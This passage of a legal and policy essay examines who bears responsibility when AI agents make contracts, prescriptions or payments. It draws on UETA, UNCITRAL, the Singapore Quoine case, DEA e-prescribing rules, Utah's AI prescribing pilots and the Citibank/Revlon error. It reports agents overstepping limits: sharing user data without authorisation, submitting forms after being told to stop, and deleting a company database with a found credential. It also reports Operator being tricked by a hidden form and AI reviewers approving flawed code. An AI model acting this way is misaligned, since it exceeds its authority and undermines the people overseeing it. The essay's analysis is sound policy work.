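The drafters' comments partly favour the homeowner. They describe a "confirmation screen" shown "to the individual", with the information the individual initially approved, and she approved 10 boxes. But they also explain that the rule exists to encourage sellers to build safeguards. This shop built one, and she arranged not to be there when it appeared. A court would probably side with the shop, at least if the shop had no sign that the customer was using an agent.

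The customer's position improves if her agent identified itself, for instance by signing its requests. The shop would then know that a person might not see its page, and could easily send the order to her phone for approval. UETA's drafters suggest something similar, a message that the individual must accept before the order is complete. The message would have to go somewhere the agent cannot reach, because an agent with access to her email could accept a message sent there.

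If paragraph 2 fails, paragraph 1 may help. It applies when the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. A party that followed the procedure can cancel if the other party didn't and would have caught the error by following it. According to the comments, this paragraph covers machine errors as well as human ones, which makes it better suited to agents. If the shop had agreed to check each order against a quantity limit signed by the homeowner but skipped the check, the homeowner could cancel. Signed payment mandates might serve as such a procedure, but only if the shop has agreed to use them.

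Otherwise the general law of mistake applies. As Stern and Greenwood summarise it, a party can escape a contract if she was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake seriously hurt her, she did not bear the risk of it, and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcement would be unconscionable. The staff of a tile shop would have no reason to suspect a mistake in an order for 100 boxes, but they should suspect one if 10,000 boxes are ordered for a small flat. In a subtler example from Stern and Greenwood, an agent books a hotel in Paris, France, and leaves a note that the guest is coming for a conference in Paris, Texas. A clerk who read the note would have reason to suspect a mistake, though it is less clear that an automatic booking system would.

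It is also uncertain whether the homeowner bears the risk. A court might decide that anyone who gives an agent a credit card accepts that it will sometimes misread a number. That seems reasonable for small errors but would be harsh if applied to every mistake the agent could make.

### Terms that only the agent has read

An agent can also enter the right quantity but accept terms the user would have refused. In *Contracting By Agent*, Patel (2026) gives the example of a household agent that buys a suitable replacement product and, in doing so, starts a recurring subscription. Section 14 leaves the terms of such a contract to ordinary law. Under that law, US courts usually enforce standard online terms if the buyer had a fair chance to read them.

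Patel argues that buyers who use agents have a better case for calling such terms unconscionable, because these buyers never visited the page where the terms appeared. The shop can answer that the buyer chose not to visit the page, and that the agent could read all the terms in seconds, while few human shoppers read them all. The buyer's argument is therefore strongest for terms that nobody would expect in an ordinary purchase, such as the subscription, and fairly weak for a standard warranty limit.

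TinyFish describes a controlled study, accepted for a 2026 conference, in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also agreed to share the user's data for personalised advertising, without asking anyone, because it concluded that the step was required. The researchers' instruction authorised only the subscription.

The federal E-SIGN Act creates a further problem for sellers. If another law requires a business to give a consumer information in writing, the business may send it electronically only with her consent. She must give or confirm that consent electronically in a way that "reasonably demonstrates" that she can open the information. If her software agent clicks for her, the click shows only that the agent can open it. Under the Act, this defect alone does not invalidate her contract, but the business might not have met its duty to inform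 her.

Patel advises businesses to decide which event counts as acceptance and to save the exact terms in force at that moment. This is sensible because a shop may change its terms between the user's instruction and the agent's click. The saved copy would prove what the agent accepted, but not that the user had authorised it.

### The Singapore case on mistaken trades

US courts have given little guidance on contracts made by AI agents. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Amazon and Perplexity concerned computer access and left the contract questions open. TinyFish calls a cryptocurrency case from Singapore the "nearest thing to a real test".

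Quoine ran an exchange where programs traded bitcoin and ether. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program behind about 98% of its market-making trades, the standing offers that keep a market active. The offers ran low, and the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

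That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software quoted 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. The going rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth around 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. A majority of four judges (Fountain Court, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020) rejected Quoine's argument that the trades were void for mistake. The customers had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the trades, and B2C2 had not known of any mistake.

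The judges had to decide whose knowledge counted, since no person at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened. They considered what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The judges thought a man who had planned to profit from such a mistake would not have reacted like that.

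Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, dissented. He thought a court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades, and that the answer was easy because the price was 250 times the market price. His test is better suited to agents than the majority's, which depends on what a programmer intended. The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. In the tile order, the developer trained a general model and the homeowner wrote 10, so no programmer chose the number 100.

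The majority's test would still apply to the seller, because an ordinary checkout is deterministic. If a seller designed a page to make agents misread the quantity, a court could find that the seller knew of the mistake and meant to profit from it. A court could find the same if a seller noticed agents regularly ordering ten times too much and left the page unchanged to profit from those orders.

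The homeowner could also argue that her case differs from the Singapore one. The judges there considered it fair to hold traders to what their programs did, at least while the programs stayed within their set limits, but her agent went beyond the only limit she had given it.

### The UN's model law

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting that explicitly covers non-deterministic systems. The UN General Assembly recommended it to governments in December 2024. Like UETA, it has no force until a legislature enacts it. Slaw's article *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including this one.

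Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. UNCITRAL's guide lists factors that may help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result alone does not prevent attribution, so the order for 100 boxes would be attributed to the homeowner.

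The optional Article 8 is more generous to the homeowner. The shop could not rely on the order if she could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. She would probably lose a dispute over 100 boxes, because the shop had no reason for suspicion, and win one over 10,000. This is a better rule for agents than section 10 of UETA, because it does not depend on whether a person or a program made the mistake. But as people learn that agents sometimes get quantities wrong, users will find it harder to argue that they could not have expected such an error.

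UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to establish what the user of an automated system knew or intended, but decided to leave that to judges. Courts in a country that enacts the model law could therefore still face the question that divided the court in Singapore.

### Signatures that a person must give

These statutes make contracting easy because a seller mostly needs to know who will pay. Other rules require a signature so that a particular person takes responsibility, as with the declaration on a US visa form. UETA preserves some of these rules. It lets a notary sign electronically, but in the drafters' example the notary is in the room with the signer and checks her identity.

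The US Patent and Trademark Office's April 2024 guidance on AI tools applies an older rule that people must personally insert their signatures in filings, often by typing their name between two slashes. A patent attorney therefore cannot let an AI agent or a secretary type it. The signature also certifies that the attorney has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law. Under UETA, by contrast, a purchase order is just as binding if an authorised employee types the buyer's name.

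The European Union's approach is more technical. Any electronic signature may have legal effect there, and most everyday purchases don't require an elaborate one. But a 2014 regulation requires an "advanced" signature to be made with a signing key that the signatory can, with a high level of confidence, use under their sole control. The signatory must be a human being. A "qualified" signature, which has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, must also meet requirements for the device and the certificate.

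If a company director gives an agent the PIN for her signing key, she no longer has sole control of it. The recipient's software would still report a valid signature, because it checks which key signed the document, not who entered the PIN. Under EU law, a company can instead use an electronic seal, which shows that a document came from the company without implying that a particular person signed it. An agent could apply the seal to a thousand invoices without suggesting that a director had read them.

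### Who pays for the agent's mistake

Suppose the tile shop agrees to take back 90 boxes but charges a 20% restocking fee. The homeowner loses $540, plus the cost of returning the heavy tiles. The order was legally hers, which settles her position with the shop, but she can still try to recover the money from the agent's developer. UNCITRAL's guide expressly leaves such claims open.

If a human agent had ignored the customer's instructions, she could usually claim the loss from that person. Software cannot pay, so she has to claim from the developer, whose terms of service will probably make that difficult. Proskauer found that terms for early AI devices disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and asked users to cover claims arising from their use. Developers of shopping agents are often exposed too. Stern and Greenwood observed that many model suppliers put much of the liability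 on the companies that build products with their models. The loss therefore tends to shift towards the customer, who is usually least able to find or fix the fault.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's fault. The law creates no new right to compensation, so the tile agent's developer could still rely on its terms of service or argue that the homeowner had switched off a purchase limit. Because the law also applies to deployers, a company whose agent sent the police a false tip could not defend itself against a lawsuit from an innocent person by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

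The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, takes a similar position. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that at a Reuters event on 25 September he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when companies had claimed an AI escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. He wants to use the FTC's existing powers and did not announce a new rule.

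That is too simple as a general account of the facts. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent forms to a government site after being told to stop before the final step. Brinsa describes another case, from April, in which a programming agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the agent found a credential that allowed the deletion, and the cloud service did not ask for a second confirmation. These cases fit Ferguson's conclusion better than his description of the facts, because people had decided what each agent could access.

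Ferguson would limit developers' liability. In 2024, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews, arguing that a supplier should not be liable just because a customer might misuse its product. The same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. Under that approach, the tile agent's developer would face more legal risk from advertising that its agent "never gets an order wrong" than from the wrong order.

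Some lawyers thought strict attribution was unfair before UETA was finished. TinyFish describes a memorandum to the drafters that would have treated a program's operations as the user's acts but allowed defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The final text does not list these defences. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have since defended the strict view. They argue that contract law depends on what a party appears to agree to, not on private intentions, so people who deploy an agent should not escape a contract by pleading ignorance of what it did.

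When an agent malfunctions, Ayres and Balkin have the better argument about how to treat the shop, which received an ordinary order and cannot inspect the agent. If buyers could cancel whenever they blamed their software, shops would have to doubt every automated order, and some buyers would blame an agent for a purchase they regretted. An exception like UNCITRAL's Article 8 would deal with extreme cases.

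Hijacking is harder because the word covers different events. If a thief steals the homeowner's password and places an order, the order is not her act, and under the UETA comments fraud and forgery are grounds for denying attribution. If text hidden on a web page tricks her agent into ordering, the agent is still hers and is using her login with her permission. OpenAI's Operator was tricked in roughly this way into making a simulated payment when researchers placed a hidden form under a harmless button. A seller that plants such a trap should not be able to enforce the order. If a stranger planted it, a court has to choose between an innocent buyer and an innocent seller.

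US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but the bank may consider the payment authorised because she gave the agent her card and told it to buy things.

Binding the homeowner to an innocent seller is defensible if she can then recover her losses from the developer, who can study such attacks across many customers and fix the product. Terms of service often prevent that recovery. A legislature could restore it for consumers by barring developers from disclaiming liability for purchases that plainly exceed a recorded instruction. The homeowner would still have to deal with 90 unwanted boxes, but the developer would owe her the $540 and the cost of sending them back.

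## Prescriptions that only a named person may sign

Under US contract law, a click made by software alone can bind the person using the software. But federal rules require prescribers to personally sign prescriptions for opioids, strong stimulants and other controlled drugs, with credentials that nobody else may use. For ordinary medicines, Utah is testing a system in which an AI decides whether to issue a prescription, and physicians are due to check a shrinking share of its decisions.

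### Getting permission to sign

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which registers prescribers of controlled drugs, set out the procedure in *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* (2010). The procedure is now in Part 1311 of the federal drug regulations. A January 2025 DEA proposal on telemedicine would require more prescribers to use it but would not change how they sign.

Suppose an AI agent works in a surgeon's session on her small clinic's prescribing system. Before she can sign anything, a federally approved company must check her identity and then issue her credentials through two channels, such as email and post. The agent could fill in the application and read her email, but it could not open the letter.

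A practitioner's credentials combine two of three factors: something she knows, such as a password; a physical trait, such as a fingerprint; and a device separate from the computer, such as a key fob that produces one-time codes. She must keep the device in her sole possession and may not share her password with any other person. She probably could not justify sharing it with an AI by arguing that software is not a person, although the Ninth Circuit held that under a different statute in the Amazon case. The signing screen must state that the two-factor step "may only be completed by the practitioner" whose name appears on the screen.

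How well the technology enforces this depends on which authentication factors are used. A fingerprint reader would stop the agent. A fob would too, unless the surgeon typed its code into her chat with the agent. A password is little protection if the browser has saved it. Some hospital products fetch the code wirelessly from a phone in the doctor's pocket. With such a product, an agent that also had the surgeon's password could sign whenever she stood near the computer, even though the rules forbid it.

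Two people must also grant her permission to sign. One enters it in the system, and the other, who must be a DEA-registered prescriber, approves it with their own two-factor credentials. An agent in the office manager's session could enter the permission, perhaps for the wrong doctor, but could not approve it. The clinic must withdraw the permission the day it discovers that she has lost her device or her registration has expired. GSA also had a deadline for removing access to its bots, which it mostly missed.

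### From draft to signature

The rules let a human agent, such as a nurse, enter a prescription for the doctor to sign. Enterprise Health's *Prescriber Responsibilities & Transmission Requirements*, a software supplier's guide, explains that the prescriber remains responsible if the prescription does not comply with the law. The federal drug statute defines an agent as a person, but the signing rules do not stop software from filling in a draft. Hospitals already use AI tools to draft other orders.

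A surgeon asks her AI agent to draft a prescription for twelve 5 mg tablets of oxycodone, an opioid. The agent clicks the wrong line in a menu and selects 30 mg tablets.

The system must show the prescriber the patient's full name, the drug, the strength, the quantity and the directions, among other details listed in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Once she marks the prescription as ready to sign, the system must not allow changes to the required details. This prevents an agent from changing the strength after she has looked. But marking a prescription as ready takes only an ordinary click in her session. Under the rules, only she may make that click, and the system cannot detect whether the agent made it.

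In the last step, the system asks the prescriber for her two authentication factors while the prescription details are still on the screen, and she legally signs by completing them, according to the eCFR's *Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription*, current to 13 August 2026. The system then digitally signs and stores the prescription. She can use her own digital certificate instead, if she has one, but *Digitally signing the prescription with the individual practitioner's private key* requires two factors for that as well. The system may not send the pharmacy a prescription signed in any other way. One signature can cover several prescriptions for the same patient, so if the agent had marked an old draft as ready, she could sign it along with the new one.

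The procedure does not establish that the surgeon read "30 mg". The rules set no minimum time for looking at the screen and do not require her to answer questions about it. She can type a password and a code in a few seconds while looking mostly at the fob. She may also see what she expects to see, as the doctor and the pharmacist did in the San Francisco overdose. Someone investigating the oxycodone prescription would have strong evidence that she was present but weak evidence that she had agreed to the strength. Holding her responsible is still defensible, because only she could compare the screen with what she had intended.

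European banks use a partial remedy. When a customer approves an online payment, EU rules generally require the bank to show her the amount and the payee, and to tie the authentication code to both. A prescribing system could similarly display "oxycodone 30 mg, 12 tablets" on the surgeon's phone, next to the button that releases the code. She could still press it without reading, but she would have the details in front of her on a device the agent does not control. Making her type the strength would demand more attention, much as retyping a patient's details did in the hospital trials.

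### After the signature

The prescribing system must keep an audit trail and check it daily for events such as unauthorised access or tampering. The people who manage access decide whether an event was a security incident and, if it was, must report it to the DEA within one business day. If the surgeon gave the agent her credentials and it signed for her, every entry would carry her name and a valid two-factor login, so the daily check would probably find nothing wrong.

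The system must also send her a monthly log of the controlled drugs she has prescribed. Enterprise Health notes that she must notify the DEA within one business day of discovering a prescription she did not sign or one that differs from what she signed. These rules would help if the agent had signed without her knowledge and she read the log herself. They would not help with the 30 mg tablets, because she signed for them. The pharmacist has a legal duty to question controlled prescriptions that seem improper and might question the strength, but a 30 mg tablet is a real product that some patients need.

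### Utah's prescribing pilots

To see whether an AI product is safe, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for one company at a time if the agency that enforces them consents. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI from Doctronic would renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, argues that the idea deserves serious analysis, because many patients struggle to see a doctor about prescriptions that change little over time.

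Doctronic's system sends renewals to pharmacies itself instead of using a doctor's session, so it is not a computer-use agent. The person whose identity is checked is the patient, who also photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system compares the photo with national prescription records, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses, and then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

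In October the state went further and began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. The price starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The table below combines Doctronic's contract with the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the office's later documents. The contract is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but the parties signed it in October 2025. The Nolla column mostly follows ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

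| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days | Start and refill topical acne treatments |
| Exclusions | Controlled drugs, injections, drugs that need routine laboratory tests, short courses of antibiotics | Oral drugs; patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne |
| First stage | A physician approves each renewal in advance, until a group of medicines reaches 250 | A physician approves each prescription in advance for 100 patients |
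| Second stage | Physicians review every renewal afterwards for 1,000 patients | A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, daily, for 500 patients |
| Third stage | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | A physician reviews a sample each week |

The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires two physicians to approve each of Nolla's first prescriptions and describes a monthly sample of at least 10% in the last stage. Accounts of Doctronic's second stage differ. The contract requires review of every renewal, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a 10% sample, which would be a far weaker check.

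The state has also removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a barbiturate, from Doctronic's list of medicines. Butalbital is a controlled substance, though federal rules have long exempted the headache tablet that was on the list. For blood thinners, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding before every refill and that a physician see the patient at around day 90. The memorandum acknowledged that a patient's full medical record matters most in long-term illness and that prescription records are a poor substitute. It still recommended only encouraging patients to share their full records, because many have no regular doctor and a strict requirement would exclude some of them.

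Legion Health also has a renewal pilot, limited to non-controlled psychiatric drugs. August AI had approval for a third renewal service but had not started it by early October.

### What the first results show

Seven months into its partnership with the state, Doctronic was still in the first stage, with physicians approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the others, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. At those rates, out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 720, the first physician would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations, and both physicians would disagree with about 22.

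The 91% is the more informative figure because second physicians saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so their opinions could raise the score but never lower it. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the office has started an independent review.

The 91% figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often two physicians disagree about the same request. The office expects companies to publish that comparison, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. The figure doesn't measure how carefully the physicians read, either. The state could test that by planting faulty renewals, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

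Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them on clinical grounds. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said the company could tune the system to approve more cases. That might spare patients some delay, but the first-stage results would then come from a system no longer in use.

In a status report about three months after launch, the office said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities when users tried to misuse the system.

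The company reports that before the Nolla pilot, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's treatment recommendations. The first 100 patients will reveal little about rare mistakes, because even if 3% of prescriptions were dangerous, there would be about a 5% chance that the first 100 contained none.

The main dispute is about what happens when advance review ends. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The state refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That is a good defence of the first stage, but the board's fear that an AI would authorise refills without the necessary oversight applies to the later stages. The American College of Physicians likewise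 objects that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

### Whose name goes on the prescription

Every prescription in Utah's pilots goes out under the licence of a human physician, whom the office calls the prescriber of record. In the first stage, a physician has looked at the case. Later, the physician can give approval through a protocol written for the AI in advance, so the prescriber of record may never have heard of the patient.

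The office says that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's contract, in which the state's licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. The promise is reasonable, because it would be unfair to discipline a physician for a decision that the state let software make. But a patient who sees a physician's name on the label would naturally assume that the physician could lose their licence over a bad decision.

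Patients keep their right to sue. Companies must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions or insure themselves, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic has such a policy. Yet the office found a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Another clause capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memorandum proposed deleting the first clause and exempting claims over renewals from the cap. The office now says that its contracts prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Customers of shopping agents have no such regulator to review the terms for them.

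### The federal bill to recognise AI as a prescriber

Utah does not treat the AI as a prescriber in its own right. The proposed Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, cleared or authorised the product. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. His 2023 version never became law, and this one will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

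The bill would help settle a question that law professor Sara Gerke raised with ASCO AI in Oncology. States can waive their own rules but not federal ones, so Gerke asks whether Nolla's product is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether an AI may prescribe at all. Utah answers the second question by saying that a physician remains the prescriber, but this becomes less convincing once physicians see only a sample.

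Even if the bill passed, it would not by itself let an AI sign oxycodone prescriptions, because it would amend the general drug law and the DEA registers prescribers under a separate statute. The bill also leaves open who would compensate a patient harmed by an AI prescriber. Suspending an AI's authorisation would hurt only the company behind it, whereas a human prescriber who is suspended could lose a career. Suspension would stop the same fault everywhere the AI is used, but all of its patients would then need another way to get their medicine.

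### A signature each time or a sample afterwards

Reviewing a sample measures how often the AI is wrong but does little to protect any one patient. Suppose Doctronic's AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and one of them is dangerous. A random 10% sample has a 10% chance of including it. Over a year, reviewers would have a 72% chance of seeing at least one of the twelve dangerous renewals, or 46% with a 5% sample. Some of the patients would have been taking the drug for weeks by then. Sampling is probably acceptable for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using if it irritates her skin. It would be a terrible way to catch a mistaken prescription for 30 mg oxycodone tablets, because the first dose could kill someone who is not used to opioids.

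A signature on every prescription could prevent that, but only if the surgeon reads the screen. Even if she doesn't, a faulty or hijacked agent cannot issue hundreds of opioid prescriptions overnight as long as the second factor needs an action from her. For controlled drugs, that alone is a good reason to keep the signature requirement.

Utah's records are better in one respect, because Doctronic's contract requires it to tell pharmacists that a renewal came from an AI and to log each of the AI's decisions. The record of the surgeon's prescription would show only her name, even if an agent had filled in every field. The DEA could keep its signing rule as strict as it is and also require prescribing systems to record which details software entered. Utah could stop presenting physicians as the prescribers in cases they have not seen, and instead name both the company and the physician who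 supervises the AI on the prescription.

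## Second approvals: the Citibank payment to Revlon's lenders and AI-written software changes

Two people must grant a prescriber the right to sign for controlled drugs, but the prescriber then signs each prescription alone. Banks require two or more people to approve each large payment. On 11 August 2020, three people working for Citibank approved a transfer meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but the bank sent roughly $900 million. The case shows how a second approval can fail even when people, not an AI, do all the looking and clicking.

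### Three approvals at Citibank

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, passing the company's payments on to the lenders. Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far. The Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), takes most of its facts from the trial judge, Jesse Furman. According to the ruling, the easiest and perhaps only way to make this payment in the bank's software was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan. Staff then had to divert the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account" that keeps the money inside the bank.

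The software sent payments to outside parties unless someone overrode the default. According to Furman's 2021 judgment, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, and this instruction was in the bank's manual. The maker, a contractor in India, filled in only PRINCIPAL. The checker, who managed the maker's team, reviewed the entry and also believed one field was enough. So did the final approver, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, who replied, "Principal is going to wash."

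When the checker took the last steps, the software displayed a warning: "Funds will be sent out of the bank. Do you want to continue?" The warning did not give the amount. The team intended to send the interest out of the bank, so the warning was consistent with a correct payment, and the checker continued.

A dialog that showed the total would probably have stopped the checker from approving the payment, because $900 million is about 115 times what the team meant to send. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money that afternoon to cover the interest, so a few lines of code that held any payment larger than the amount received would also have caught the error, even if nobody understood the three fields.

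Citibank discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned their share, but the managers of others refused to return about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could keep it. In September 2022 the Second Circuit overturned his judgment, because the managers had notice of the mistake and the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment.

The bank required three people to approve the payment, a procedure it called "six-eye" approval. A record of the three approvals would have been accurate, but all three people had misunderstood the payment in the same way. An extra reviewer is good at catching a slip, such as a mistyped digit, because they are unlikely to make the same one. They are much less likely to catch a false belief they share with their colleagues, especially if they all look at the same screen.

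### What a second reviewer adds

The value of a second reviewer depends on how many errors they catch that the first reviewer missed. Suppose 1,000 faulty payments reach two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors. The first misses 100. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, the second misses 10 of those 100, and 1% of the faulty payments get past both. If the two tend to miss the same errors, and the second misses 60 of the 100, 6% get past both.

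The second reviewer can miss the same share of errors in both cases. Someone who misses 60 of the 100 errors the first reviewer missed, and 40 of the 900 the first reviewer caught, still misses 10% overall. A bank that tests its reviewers one at a time therefore can't tell whether its two-person rule lets through 1% of errors or 6%. To find out, it would have to plant errors and count how many get past both people.

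In general, if each reviewer misses a share *p* of errors, the share that gets past both is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *r* is the correlation between their misses. In the example, *r* is 0 when 1% get through and about 0.56 when 6% do. If the reviewers always miss the same errors, *r* is 1 and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed, which is roughly what happened with the three fields at Citibank.

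The same multiplication works when one party prepares a payment and another checks it. The rates in this table are invented.

| Who prepares and who checks | Faulty payments prepared, per 10,000 | Share the checker misses | Faulty payments sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, then another person | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| An agent, then a person who reads carefully | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| An agent, then a person who has stopped reading | 100 | 60% | 60 |
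| A person, then an agent | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| An agent, then a copy of the same model | 100 | 60% | 60 |

In the third row, the agent makes a third as many errors as the human clerk, but the company sends twice as many faulty payments as it would with two careful people. This is a realistic worry because of approval fatigue, and Anthropic's testers let through most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

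Having an agent check a person's work is more promising. A clerk's typical slips, such as swapping two digits when tired, are mostly unrelated to the ways a model fails, so the 10% in the fourth row may be achievable. An agent that only compares documents would still miss a good forgery.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

A company that wants one agent to do the work and another to approve it could use models from two developers. The models' mistakes should then overlap less, but probably not by as much as the company hopes.

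*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a set with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. Accurate models also did so more often than weak ones, even across companies, so improving the models may not solve the problem.

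More recent studies also find that models' errors overlap a lot. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. One of the three models, GPT-4o, is long out of date.

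The 60% that Kim and colleagues found counts only cases where both models were wrong, so it measures something different from the 60% in the arithmetic above. It excludes cases where the first model was wrong and the reviewer was right, which are the cases that make a second check worthwhile.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They measured the similarity of 38 models' answers to open-ended questions by compressing each pair's answers together, since texts with similar patterns compress better as one file. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, overlap in wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Comparing the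 meaning of the answers did not predict which models would fail together.

Choosing a dissimilar pair roughly halved the excess overlap. Tieman and Markou write that a reviewer with the same weaknesses as the model it checks adds only "nominal redundancy". They did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a working system safer, so a company should still plant its own errors to test its reviewer.

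### Models that review each other's code

Code review is closer to an approval than a quiz is, because the reviewer receives finished work and decides whether to accept it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten current models each review 2,180 finished code changes. Half of the changes were wrong, although the model that wrote them had submitted them as complete. The share of wrong changes that a reviewer accepts can therefore be used in the arithmetic as the share of the first party's missed errors that the second party also misses.

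Three OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of the wrong changes they had written themselves, and 37% to 52% of those written by other models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong changes and 75% of the others'. By this measure, the 60% in the last row of the invented table was too favorable to a pair of identical models. Four of the ten reviewers showed no clear preference for their own work, mainly because they accepted nearly everything.

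The OpenAI models look like the better reviewers until one counts the correct changes they rejected. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents complete about 95% of requests when given them one at a time. Suppose, then, that a company receives 1,000 changes, of which 50 are wrong. At the measured rates, four of the reviewers would do the following:

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, of 50 | Correct changes rejected, of 950 |
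|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 | 27 | 394 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 555 |

A team that used GPT-6 Astra this way would face 555 false alarms and would soon start overriding its rejections, as doctors override drug alerts. The test was hard because the researchers' checks had already removed the obvious mistakes. Comparing a bank account number with the one on file is much easier, and models should do far better at it.

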